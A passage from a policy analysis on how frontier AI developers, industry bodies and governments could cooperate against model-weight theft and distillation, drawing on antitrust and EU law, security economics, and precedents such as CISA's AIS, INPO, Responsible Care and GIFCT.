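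The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes requiring companies that claim the antitrust protection to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once the models have passed independent risk evaluations. The public would get these models in return for allowing the largest developers to cooperate. The institute wants more American open models partly because Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5% for American models.

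The trade would help smaller companies that can't afford to train their own models. But a developer that only wants to warn a rival about a stolen payment card is unlikely to publish a valuable model in exchange for legal protection. It would probably keep quiet or take the legal risk. The condition makes more sense for agreements to delay releases, because those could harm customers more and companies can't safely make them without an exemption.

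### European law

American companies that sell in Europe also have to follow EU competition law. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty prohibits agreements that restrict competition, but allows some that bring enough benefits to consumers. A 2023 regulation exempts certain joint research projects in advance. Felstead quotes the regulation's reasoning that these projects are most likely to bring progress when the partners contribute complementary skills, assets or activities.

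Developers might use that exemption to build better detection software together, but it generally covers competitors only if their combined market share is 25% or less, which the largest developers may well exceed. It also doesn't cover agreements to refuse customers. An American exemption wouldn't bind the European Commission, so if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google jointly banned a customer in France, they could still have to justify the ban under EU law even if they met every condition of the 2026 bill.

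## Why do rivals hold back, and what has voluntary cooperation achieved in other industries?

A company may decide not to warn a rival even if its lawyers approve. Sending a warning takes staff time, may embarrass the sender, and helps a competitor. Economists who have modelled these incentives for ordinary computer security predict that companies left to themselves will share too little. Experience in other industries mostly supports this prediction, although American nuclear plant operators have inspected each other's plants for more than 40 years.

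### Reasons to keep a warning private

Suppose Anthropic spends two weeks tracing a network of resellers. It then has to spend a few more days removing customers' details and writing up the evidence so that others can use its findings. OpenAI and Google can then use the report with almost no effort. If each company expects the others to investigate, it may investigate less itself, which economists call free riding.

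A warning also reveals something about its sender. A company that warns of an intruder using a stolen administrator password admits that one of its own passwords was stolen. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) cites evidence that some breaches significantly reduce a company's market value, so executives have good reason to fear that a warning will leak. Warnings about distillers can also reveal customers. If Anthropic lists the large accounts it has suspended and one turns out to be innocent, it has identified a big customer to its rivals just when that customer is angry with Anthropic.

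A company may even gain from a rival's breach because, as Gordon and colleagues point out, some of the victim's lost sales go to its competitors. For AI developers, this depends on what the thief does. If news of a break-in leads a bank to switch from Claude to GPT, OpenAI gains a customer. But if the thief sells a cheap copy of Claude, OpenAI loses customers too. Rivals therefore have more reason to help each other against copies that reach the market than against break-ins that mainly embarrass the victim.

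Companies also have a selfish reason to share. Fisher (2003) reports on a model by two Harvard researchers in which companies that share data about attacks become less attractive targets. This makes sense for criminals who want to reuse a method, since one they try on a sharing company may soon stop working elsewhere. It is less relevant to a government that wants one particular AI model and will pay for a new method to get it.

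### Whose effort decides the outcome?

How much free riding matters depends on how the companies' efforts combine. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* distinguishes three cases, using a city's defences as an example. If everyone helps to build one wall, its strength may depend on the total effort. If the wall has a low point, attackers will climb over there, so the city's safety depends on the weakest effort. If the city has several walls, one behind another, its safety depends on the highest wall.

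Detecting distillation depends mostly on the companies' total effort, because each company sees part of a campaign and every report reveals more of it. Suppose a campaign that nobody notices costs each of six developers $1 million. A week of investigation costs $100,000 and halves the chance that the campaign goes unnoticed, and everyone learns the result. A company that considers only its own losses would save an expected $500,000 from the first week, $250,000 from the second and $125,000 from the third. A fourth week would save it only $62,500, less than the week costs, so it would stop after three. Once one company has done those three weeks, the other five have no reason to do any.

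Each week is worth six times as much to the six developers together, so the fourth and fifth weeks are also worth paying for. Five weeks would reduce the chance of missing the campaign to about 3%, compared with 12.5% after three. Adding more developers would widen the gap, because the benefit to the group grows while each company's own calculation stays the same. Varian shows that when companies differ in this case, the one with the most to gain relative to its costs does all the work. That may be the wrong company, since another might be able to do the same work more cheaply.

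Finding a flaw is closer to the case in which only the best effort counts. If one researcher discovers a weakness in a chip that every developer uses, the others don't need to discover it again. Most companies can leave this work to the best team, but that team will do too little if it considers only its own benefit, and its findings help the others only if it reports them.

The weakest defence matters most in weight theft, because a thief who wants any one of several equivalent models needs to break into only one company. This is partly true of distillation too, since a distiller can move to a provider that hasn't blocked it.

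In Varian's version of the weakest-defence case, no company benefits from doing more than the least careful one, so effort settles at or below the level that the least motivated company would choose. Many such levels are stable, including very low ones, because each company matches the lowest effort. If one company moves first and the others can see what it did, they match its effort, up to the least motivated company's limit, and all end up at the best of the stable levels. This supports letting rivals see credible evidence of a company's security, though the least motivated company still won't do more than suits it.

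Varian also considers how to make that company do more. He finds that making companies pay for any failure, however careful they were, doesn't generally work here. A rule that makes a company pay the others' losses only if it fell below a set standard can work, partly because everyone then knows which level to aim for.

### Five companies with equivalent models

In practice, the weakest company is rarely the only one that matters, because a well-defended company can also be unlucky. Suppose five companies have equivalent models and each has a 0.9 chance of resisting a serious attempt to steal the weights. If an attacker tries all five, the chance that all five resist is 0.9^5, or about 0.59.

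| Defences | Chance that all five hold |
|---|---|
| Every company at 0.9 | 0.59 |
| One company at 0.99, the others at 0.9 | 0.65 |
| Every company at 0.95 | 0.77 |

One company can therefore cut its own risk by 90% and barely change the overall result. Even if its risk fell to zero, the figure would rise only to 0.66.

The comparison between the last two rows is slightly unfair, because five moderate improvements may cost more than one large one. Suppose each halving of a company's risk costs the same. The budget that takes one company from 0.9 to 0.99 could then take all five to about 0.937, and the chance that all hold would be 0.72. Spreading the money is still better, though by less than in the table.

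The weakest company matters much more when defences are unequal. If four companies each have a 0.99 chance of preventing theft and the fifth has a 0.5 chance, the chance that all five succeed is 0.48. Making the four strong companies perfect would raise it only to 0.50, while bringing the weak one up to 0.9 would raise it to 0.86.

These figures assume that the attacker makes one attempt on each company, that the attempts succeed or fail independently, that one stolen model does as much harm as five, and that no freely available model is as good. If the attacker made a second independent round of attempts, the chance that all five companies held through both would fall from 0.59 to 0.35. If the companies instead use the same software, and a method works on either all of them or none, the chance that all five hold against one attempt rises to 0.9. But such a shared weakness is no reason for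 comfort, because a successful attack would get the thief all five models.

The example also leaves out the companies' own interests. Each has a strong reason to protect its own weights whatever its rivals do, so it won't just match the least careful one. But it lacks a reason to spend extra for the public's sake, and more so when its rivals are careless. If the other four each have a 0.9 chance of holding, a company that improves its own chance from 0.9 to 0.95 raises the chance that all five hold by about 3.3 percentage points. If the others are at 0.5, the same improvement adds only 0.3 points. Anthropic's decision to recommend RAND's SL4 to the whole industry without promising to reach it alone fits this reasoning.

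### Does sharing make companies spend less?

A company may cut its own security budget if a rival's warnings replace some of the work it would otherwise pay for. Gordon and colleagues model two firms, where each firm's risk of a breach depends on its own spending and on the part of the other's spending that reaches it as shared information. They find that sharing lowers each firm's spending whenever the shared information reduces the benefit to that firm of spending another dollar of its own.

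In the simplest version, a dollar's worth of shared information replaces a dollar of the recipient's own spending. Suppose two firms would each spend $10 million alone, and each shares a quarter of what it learns. Both then cut their spending to $8 million. Each gets another $2 million worth of protection from its rival, so it is as secure as before and has saved $2 million.

Sharing can also raise or lower a firm's security, depending on how well the rival's information substitutes for the firm's own work. In one of the paper's formulas, the firm's work and the rival's information multiply each other's effect. If a breach would cost 100 units, a firm acting alone spends 9 and has a 10% risk of a breach. If both firms share three-quarters of what they learn, each spends 4 and its risk falls to 5%. In a second formula, sharing cuts the firm's spending from 1.70 to 1.56 but raises its risk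 slightly, from 0.185% to 0.194%.

A firm could use its rival's help to cut its own security spending until it is exactly as secure as before. If another dollar of spending at that point would do more good than it used to, the firm will stop cutting sooner and end up safer. If the dollar would do less, the firm will cut further and end up less safe. Both firms still gain financially, because the savings exceed any extra expected losses. For AI developers this isn't entirely reassuring, because the public bears part of the harm from a stolen model, and that part doesn't appear in a company's accounts.

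There may be exceptions. In Khilar's experiments, knowing a few of the accounts in a distillation campaign made a provider's monitor much better at finding the rest. A company that received such a tip might get more from its own monitoring and decide to spend more on it. Gordon and colleagues mention this possibility but consider it unrealistic for computer security in general.

The model's least encouraging result is that when two firms can choose how much to share, neither shares anything. If Anthropic told OpenAI more, OpenAI would need to do less research of its own and would have less to tell Anthropic in return. The model produces this result even though it assumes that sharing costs nothing and that neither firm profits from the other's breach, so embarrassment and competition would be additional obstacles.

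But in the model, firms decide only once. Real companies deal with each other for years and can stop helping a rival that never reciprocates, so some sharing is possible without outside pressure. Companies didn't seem to share much in 2003. In a survey the paper cites, about 48% of respondents said their company told nobody after a security incident, and less than 10% said it told an ISAC.

Gordon and colleagues suggest that the body running the exchange could charge each member for the losses the others actually suffer, and pay each member a fixed subsidy equal to the losses expected if everyone behaved well. Each firm would then want to reduce everyone's losses. However, the body would need to know how much each breach cost and how each firm's security worked, and rivals are especially reluctant to disclose either.

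### An exchange that depended on a few contributors

The American government has tested voluntary sharing on a large scale. Since 2016, its cybersecurity agency, CISA, has run Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a free system through which government agencies, companies and foreign partners exchange threat indicators. *Implementation of CISA 2015*, a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, notes that outside organisations previously had no readily available way to share these indicators. The 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act also gave companies antitrust protection for exchanging them, so AIS shows what may happen once antitrust risk is removed.

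CISA is part of the Department of Homeland Security, whose inspector general has audited the system several times. The figures below come from the inspector general's 2025 report, *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing*.

| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 million |
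| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

Participation grew early on, but most participants were free riders who received indicators without sharing any. According to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *DHS Made Limited Progress to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2020), only 2 of the 188 participants shared indicators with CISA in 2017, and 9 of 252 did so in 2018.

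The volume of indicators depended on even fewer contributors. It collapsed in 2022 when one federal agency, which had supplied about 9 million indicators, stopped sharing because of what The Record describes as unspecified security concerns. It rose tenfold in 2024, mainly because a cybersecurity platform had joined that March and passed on data from its own customers. That company supplied 89% of the indicators in the collection open to all participants.

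The indicators weren't always useful, either. In the 2020 audit, 11 of 17 participants said they lacked the context to decide what to do. A company can't tell from a network address alone whether to block it, watch it or search old records for it. Yet 5 of the 17 found the program effective or helpful, and the private participants the auditors interviewed for the 2025 report also valued it. Only 10 of the 135 participants the auditors contacted for that report gave feedback, so people who cared about AIS were probably overrepresented.

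Participants had little incentive to contribute because they received the same information either way. Poor management was also part of the explanation. In 2017 and 2018, CISA had no staff dedicated to the program, and its manager went from spending 50% of her time on it to 20%. A better-run exchange might have attracted more contributors under the same rules.

### Nuclear operators who inspect each other

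American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, in which a reactor core partly melted. An INPO representative said the industry had confused safety with following the rules, according to a transcript published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal safety regulator. The utilities wanted to help each other do more than the rules required.

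INPO's members helped write its performance standards and committed to meeting them. INPO monitors operating data continuously and sends teams to review the plants. When a team finds a good practice at one plant, INPO passes it on to the others. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, reports that every American utility with a nuclear plant is a member, and quotes the NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, calling the reviews "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does."

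Nuclear utilities accept oversight by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) partly because they share a reputation. The public doesn't distinguish much between nuclear companies, so a serious accident at one could close them all. Utilities also share costs, and leaving INPO could be expensive. Devanney, who writes a blog about nuclear power, argues that federal law on accident compensation had made the plants insurers of each other. He says a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. Camacho says, more cautiously, that insurers use INPO's practices as a key reference when they decide whether to cover a reactor and at what price.

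INPO can also turn to the regulator, the NRC. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that by 2000 INPO had twice given the NRC its assessment of a member, and that in one case the NRC inspected the plant and ordered a shutdown. INPO therefore doesn't need the power to close a plant itself, because a utility that ignores a bad review knows that the NRC may see the review and can close the plant.

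INPO's contribution to safety is hard to measure because every American operator belongs to it, so there are no similar plants outside it to compare. MIT research from 1998 associated its work with fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), a report from the industry's trade association, NEI, attributes part of the improvement over the previous 20 years to INPO, along with the regulator (the NRC), the utilities' own safety culture and a change in how the NRC assesses risk.

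INPO may not always include every nuclear operator. Of nine companies in a government pilot program for new reactors, Camacho found only one in INPO's program for suppliers. Some of the others are considering it, and Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit fully because INPO's methods might not suit small reactors. That concern is reasonable because INPO developed its methods for large conventional plants. But this would be a poor time for newcomers to stay out of INPO, because the NRC's chair has justified plans for fewer inspections by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture, which INPO maintains.

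INPO's success has attracted imitators. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a White House commission considered recommending a similar body for offshore drilling. The commission's co-chairman said the body would be in addition to strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal (2010).

### A chemical industry code without inspectors

The American chemical industry also had a damaged reputation. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and favourable opinion of the industry in the United States fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In 1989 the industry's main trade association created Responsible Care, a code of more than 100 management practices that all its members had to adopt.

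The code required companies to follow certain practices but set no targets for results. For example, they had to keep reducing pollution, but by no specified amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could meet that requirement by using less paper in its offices. One board member called the association's approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Each member assessed its own progress once a year, and the association had not expelled anyone for failing.

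King and Lenox tested whether the code made a difference, using the reports that American factories must send to the government about their releases of toxic chemicals. Their data ran from 1987 to 1996 and covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies, of which 130 were in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They gave more dangerous chemicals more weight and compared each facility's emissions with those expected from a facility of its size in the same part of the industry. They then compared how fast member and non-member companies improved.

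They found no evidence that Responsible Care had made its members improve faster. *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an article in Duke University's student newspaper, the Duke Chronicle, later reported a stronger finding from Lenox, that members had improved significantly more slowly than the industry as a whole.

The study also found that members tended to be larger and better known, so they had more to lose from the industry's bad reputation. They also tended to pollute more than similar companies in their part of the industry, and some may have joined because membership made them look as responsible as everyone else. Companies that pollute a lot should find early improvements easier to make, which makes it more disappointing that members didn't improve faster.

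This is better evidence than exists for INPO because it compares companies inside and outside the program, but it isn't conclusive. The code covered more than toxic emissions, and it might have prevented accidents that don't show up in the data. Members were also supposed to help their suppliers and customers, so some non-members may have improved because of the code, which would make members look worse by comparison.

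King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation is difficult to sustain without explicit penalties. In a later Tuck School of Business article, *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King adds that the more successful programs often use third parties to check compliance, and rely on campaign groups or the threat of regulation to discipline members. He also says that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox helped Responsible Care achieve its promise. The program's early failure therefore doesn't show that it could never work.

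### Shared fingerprints of terrorist videos

In 2017 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), from which CNAS took its idea of sharing hashed prompts. Members add the hashes of terrorist videos to a shared database, and each company decides under its own rules whether to remove a match.

Most of the usual reasons for not sharing information are weak here. A platform already needs the hash for its own use, so sharing it takes little extra work. The hash reveals almost nothing about the platform's customers or security, and no company gains much when a rival carries a massacre video. One company's discovery can also save the others from repeating the work. Governments had been pressing platforms to remove such material, so all the platforms had a reason to show results.

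People can edit a video to change its fingerprint. After a gunman livestreamed his attack on mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019, Facebook said it had found more than 800 visually distinct versions of the footage and shared them through the database. Rewording a prompt would likewise change its hash, and a prompt's purpose is less clear than a massacre video's.

The evidence for GIFCT's effectiveness is weaker than the evidence on AIS or Responsible Care. The number of hashes in its database doesn't show how much material members would have missed without them, or how often a mistaken hash has led several platforms to remove legitimate news footage. GIFCT shows that competitors under outside pressure will share a narrow kind of information when they lose little by doing so, but it offers little evidence on whether they would share news of their own failures.

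### How AI developers differ

The FMF's small size should make cooperation easier. It has six members, while AIS once had 304. King and Lenox, discussing earlier work on collective action, note that one or two companies in a small group may care enough about the result to do more than their share. Six companies can also notice when one of them never contributes, and can stop sending it their warnings.

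But a small group offers little privacy. If an unnamed FMF member reports that somebody has stolen part of its weights, the other five can probably guess which member it is. The exchange also depends heavily on each contributor. If Anthropic and Google supplied most of the indicators about distillation and one of them left, the other members would lose much of their information about the campaigns, as AIS participants did when a single agency stopped sharing.

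AI developers also compete more directly than the founders of INPO did. In 1979 most American electric utilities had a monopoly in their own region, so a utility could tell others how a valve had failed without losing customers to them. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers. They may find it easier to start by sharing information that has little commercial value, such as the network address used in a failed break-in, than by accepting the frank reviews that nuclear operators do.

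AI systems also change faster than nuclear plants. INPO can compare plants that have run for decades, and King and Lenox had ten years of emissions data. A frontier developer may replace its main model and much of the software around it within a few months, so an inspection in March could cover systems that are no longer in use by September. INPO's continuous monitoring would suit AI developers better than an annual visit, but the monitors would need access that a thief would value.

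Finally, nuclear and chemical companies mainly guard against accidents, whereas AI developers also have to guard against thieves, who look for the company with the worst inspection report. Varian models a contest in which a defender and an attacker each decide how much effort is worthwhile. If the defender has more at stake, relative to the effort required, than the attacker does, the attacker gives up and the defender needs to do just enough to keep it away. If the attacker has the advantage, the defender has to do everything it can, and the attacker keeps trying.

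A criminal gang might fall into the first group, and shared warnings could help keep it there by making each method work fewer times. A government that badly wants a frontier model may well fall into the second. Sharing indicators would not be enough against that attacker. Each rival would also have to accept the expensive, slow security that none wants to adopt alone.

AI developers may also feel less pressure to cooperate than the nuclear operators in INPO. A reactor accident is hard to hide and hurts the whole industry, whereas the theft of a company's model weights can stay secret, so its rivals may never learn that they had a reason to cooperate.

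## What can governments do that an industry body cannot?

Governments can spy on the people who steal models, require companies to guard their weights, punish thieves and question executives. The Frontier Model Forum has none of these powers. So far, though, the US government doesn't appear to have opened the information center it planned for AI threats. California and New York let developers write their own security plans, and no agency or court appears to have punished anyone for distilling an American model.

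### How secret intelligence reaches a company

A developer usually notices an attack only once it reaches the developer's systems. An intelligence agency may learn of it sooner by intercepting the attackers' messages. For example, the agency might read that a foreign spy service has recruited a technician at a data center that stores a developer's model weights. Rival developers couldn't have given that warning, because the technician hasn't done anything unusual yet.

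If the agency passes on the technician's name and the developer fires him the next day, the spy service may realise that someone is reading its messages and change how it communicates. The agency can brief the few people at the company who hold security clearances, but they can't tell their colleagues why they want his access reviewed. The agency can also remove everything that points to its source and send the rest, which may amount to advice to check contractors at that site. Or it can publish a general warning, as three agencies did about distillation in September 2026. That helps every developer a little, but the attackers can read it too.

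In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) argues that too much knowledge of AI threats stays classified. She proposes a fusion center, where analysts from different organisations combine what they know.

Developers and officials already meet in classified settings to test models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, evaluates models before release, and all five major American labs take part, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May. These tests measure models' capabilities rather than their developers' security, but developers and officials could use the same contacts to share warnings about model theft.

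### The information center in the AI Action Plan

The White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan called for an AI information sharing and analysis center (AI-ISAC). The Department of Homeland Security would lead it, together with CAISI and the White House's cyber director. It would be the first such center for a technology rather than a sector of the economy.

The plan says the center should spread information "across U.S. critical infrastructure sectors", such as power companies and hospitals. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, object that this serves organisations that use AI and leaves out the companies that develop it. The two groups do need different warnings. A hospital needs to know that a malicious document can manipulate its chatbot, while a developer needs to know which spy service is trying to recruit its engineers.

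Banerjee and Aarne want the center to include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, four cloud companies, and agencies including the NSA and the FBI. The agencies would supply profiles of attackers, details of unpublished software flaws, and alerts about operations in progress. The companies would supply incident reports and details of new attack methods. Banerjee and Aarne point out that the FMF's exchange has no government participation and lacks the legal protection that sensitive information requires. They also want an explicit safe harbor that would protect companies from liability for sharing information on attacks specific to machine learning, such as data poisoning.

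Their criticism may prove partly wrong, because the center's design is not final. Cybersecurity Dive expects it to help AI companies exchange information about threats and brief the government. IT-ISAC, the information technology industry's existing center, would prefer no new body, as the title of its *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* makes clear. An existing center already has members and sharing agreements, but it would still need the frontier developers to join and the intelligence agencies to trust it.

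On 3 February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior official at the cybersecurity agency CISA, said that a draft memo on the AI-ISAC was circulating among agencies. He gave no launch date, and Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) quotes him describing an "ongoing policy dialogue". The government doesn't appear to have opened the center since then. In October 2025 an association of information-sharing bodies launched its own "AI-ISAC" at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida, according to AI-ISAC's *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025), but this is not the center in the Action Plan.

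The White House moved much faster on software flaws. President Trump ordered a clearinghouse for them in June 2026, and officials announced it as Gold Eagle on 14 July. AI developers and infrastructure companies send it flaws that AI models have discovered. Its staff check the reports, remove duplicates and coordinate the repairs. The repairs could prevent some thefts, since a developer's servers may run the repaired software, but Gold Eagle isn't meant for reports of distillers or intruders. Participation is voluntary, and Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* advises companies to consider, before joining, how Gold Eagle will handle liability and confidentiality.

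In October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI firms, infrastructure companies and civil society groups (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*). CISA had no visible part in it and was still missing from public discussions of the group a month later (Geller, 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*). Its absence is odd because CISA co-wrote the distillation advisory, runs the government's existing exchange of threat indicators and was helping to plan the AI-ISAC. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes an August report whose proposals would give CISA a clearer role: the government would treat AI as critical infrastructure and make the agency responsible for protecting models and data centers.

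Companies also need to know that what they tell the government won't be used against them. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives them some legal protection, and CNAS (2026) noted in March that the administration relies heavily on the voluntary cooperation the Act makes possible. Congress let the Act lapse temporarily in September 2025. According to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, some companies said they would keep sharing anyway, while others wouldn't say whether they would. FDD also noted that companies had no assurance of legal protection for joint talks under a planned framework for consulting infrastructure operators. CISA launched that framework, ANCHOR-CI, in July (Edwards, 2026, *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*).

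### Which laws require companies to protect their weights?

Three American states have passed laws on frontier AI that cover weight security. The EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable models, and its code of practice sets out one way to comply.

| Rule | Who is covered | What it requires for weights | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations | Publish and follow a plan to secure unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders or outsiders | In force since 1 January 2026 |
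| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, defined much as in California | Much the same as in California | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Safeguards against theft, tampering and unauthorised access | From 1 January 2027 |
| EU code of practice | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes above 10^25 calculations | Decide which attackers to defend against, including insiders and outsiders who don't work for a state, and protect the weights accordingly | AI Act duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |

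These rules cover companies that the FMF doesn't. SpaceXAI isn't an FMF member, but it signed the safety and security chapter of the EU code under the name xAI. Meta refused to sign the code, but it still has to meet the AI Act's security requirement in some other way if it sells a sufficiently powerful model in Europe.

California requires covered companies to explain how they approach weight security but sets no minimum level, such as RAND's SL3. A company complies if it follows its own published plan, however modest, and may violate the law if it falls short of an ambitious one, which could encourage companies to promise less. Still, the law makes voluntary promises binding, because the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York's attorney general can also seek penalties, according to Mondaq's *NY Enacts RAISE Act Amid Federal AI Security Push*.

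Illinois seems to go further. Nee writes in *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights* that the state's law, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, requires developers to adopt safeguards. How much further the law goes depends on how strictly the state judges whether those safeguards are adequate.

The EU asks for more detail than California. A company that signs the code must say which attackers it is defending against, and the minimum list roughly matches the criminals and insiders covered by RAND's SL3. The company must add any other attackers it expects, so a developer of a very capable model would find it hard to leave out foreign spies. The European Commission's AI Office checks compliance and can demand documents. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10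 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $300 million, which is 300 times California's maximum for a single violation.

The code exempts a model if anyone can download a more capable one. The best open models are only about four months behind the most capable models, so many older models could soon qualify. The exemption makes sense as a safety rule, but it does not protect the developer's sales.

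The rules also differ on when a company must report a theft. California's definition of a critical safety incident covers stolen weights only if the theft results in death or injury. That definition wouldn't require a developer to tell the state that a foreign government had quietly copied its best model. Publicly traded companies must disclose a serious breach only if it matters to investors. Under the EU code, a company must send the AI Office a first report within five days of learning that someone has taken its weights.

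A regulator can't learn from any of this whether a skilled spy service could break in. Banerjee and Aarne propose that American intelligence agencies try to break in themselves. The program would start with one or two volunteer developers and add two or three more in the second year. By the third year it could become compulsory for developers with large federal contracts. The detailed results would stay secret, and the companies would share anonymous lessons. Private testers can't fully imitate a state attacker, so this is one of the most useful things a government could offer. The proposal mainly concerns tampering with models, but it is also relevant to theft, because a team that can reach the systems where a developer trains a model has done much of the work of stealing it.

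The state laws may not last. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with his policy of light regulation, and the department set up a task force for this. In February Mondaq reported no public sign that the task force had acted against any state. If the task force wins such cases before Congress passes its own law, American developers will be left mostly with their voluntary promises.

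### Punishing thieves and distillers

Prosecutors have the strongest case when an employee steals files and stays where authorities can arrest them. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Starting in 2022, he had copied thousands of pages about the chips and software in Google's AI data centers while secretly working with Chinese companies. Google didn't find out until late 2023. Ding took plans rather than model weights, but prosecutors could use the same laws against someone who stole weights.

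The US government can do much less about a thief in China than about one at home. The United States has no extradition treaty with China, so an indictment mainly limits where the accused can travel. Against companies, officials have used trade restrictions. The Commerce Department put Zhipu on its Entity List in January 2025, accusing it of helping to modernise China's military. Suppliers need a licence to send American goods, software or technology to a company on the list.

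This hasn't stopped Zhipu, which Anthropic says sent Claude millions of requests in June and July 2026. A joint report published in November by the House homeland security and China committees (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2026) notes that a federal standards agency called Zhipu's newest model the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. The Entity List isn't well suited to distillation because a distiller buys answers without receiving the software, and the Commerce Department has generally not treated the remote use of software on an American server as an export.

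Governments may find it easier to bring cases over chips than over distillation. On 22 July Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that Moonshot may have run a covert platform to distill American models and may have trained its own models on advanced systems it wasn't allowed to have. Those systems were presumably export-controlled chips. If so, prosecutors could act against the suppliers without having to prove that distillation is illegal.

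The government could also punish distillers by keeping their models out of the American market. The House report found that Chinese open-weight models were already in wide use. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists Airbnb, DoorDash and the developer of the coding tool Cursor among the users. A ban would be hard to enforce because anyone can download such a model, adapt it and rename it. It would also raise costs for companies that chose these models because they were cheap and good.

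A law that took effect in 2023 requires the president to sanction foreigners who knowingly take part in significant thefts of American trade secrets that threaten national security. Stealing a model's weights would probably qualify. Whether distillation qualifies depends on whether a model's answers can reveal a trade secret, which American courts don't appear to have decided.

### Would a distiller lose in court?

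Suppose a reseller opens 5,000 accounts under false names and sells Claude's answers to a Chinese developer. Older cases about copying websites and databases give some idea of what Anthropic could win in court.

Anthropic could sue the reseller for breaking its terms of service. In 2022 a federal judge ruled that hiQ Labs had broken LinkedIn's terms by collecting data from profiles and using fake accounts. But Anthropic's contract is with the reseller, which may have little money, and Anthropic would have to prove what it lost. The reseller could cite a 2024 decision against X, the social network. The judge held that X couldn't use its terms to control the copying of posts it didn't own, because federal copyright law governs that copying. AI developers usually give customers the rights to a model's answers, and in 2025 an appeals court confirmed that a work needs a human author to be copyrighted.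 Anthropic could reply that it is only enforcing a promise not to build a competing model, not claiming to own the answers.

Computer crime law might cover some of the accounts. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that a police officer who was allowed to use a database didn't break the federal hacking law by searching it for an improper reason. A distiller with a valid account could make the same argument, but one who used a stolen API key could not. Banning a distiller may also strengthen the case against it. In 2016, an appeals court held that Power Ventures broke the law by continuing to access Facebook after receiving a written demand from Facebook to stop. A developer that knows who is behind a group of accounts therefore has a reason to send a formal letter as well as close the accounts.

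Trade secret law allows reverse engineering, which means studying a product to learn how it works, and distillation somewhat resembles it, but courts don't allow every way of collecting information. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), someone used a program to collect tens of millions of insurance quotes from a free website. An appeals court said that the whole database could be a trade secret even though anyone could look up a single quote, and that taking so much of it by machine could be improper. A developer would cite this case against a distiller who sent millions of requests. The distiller would answer that it copied no database, because the answers didn't exist until the model wrote them. Hidden reasoning is easier to defend as a secret because the developer deliberately withholds it.

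The legal case is clearer for stolen weights, but the owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep them secret. If a developer let 2,000 employees copy its weights, a thief's lawyer might use that against it. A common security standard would make it easier for a careful company to prove its case and harder for a careless one.

### What became of the April pledge?

In his April 2026 memorandum, Kratsios promised that the administration would share information about foreign distillation campaigns with American developers and help them coordinate their defences. He also said it would explore ways to hold the foreign companies accountable.

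The administration has partly kept the first promise. It publicly accused Moonshot in July, and the September advisory described the distillers' methods in some detail. Officials may have told the companies more in private. The administration has done less visible work on coordination. The advisory recommended that companies set up their own exchange of intelligence, five months after the White House had offered to help. Members of Congress, not the White House, proposed the antitrust bill that would make such an exchange easier.

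On accountability, the administration has mostly made accusations. The House report in November evidently judged that the government hadn't done enough to share threat information or impose costs for "illicit extraction", since it still had whole groups of recommendations on both.

### Khanna's letters

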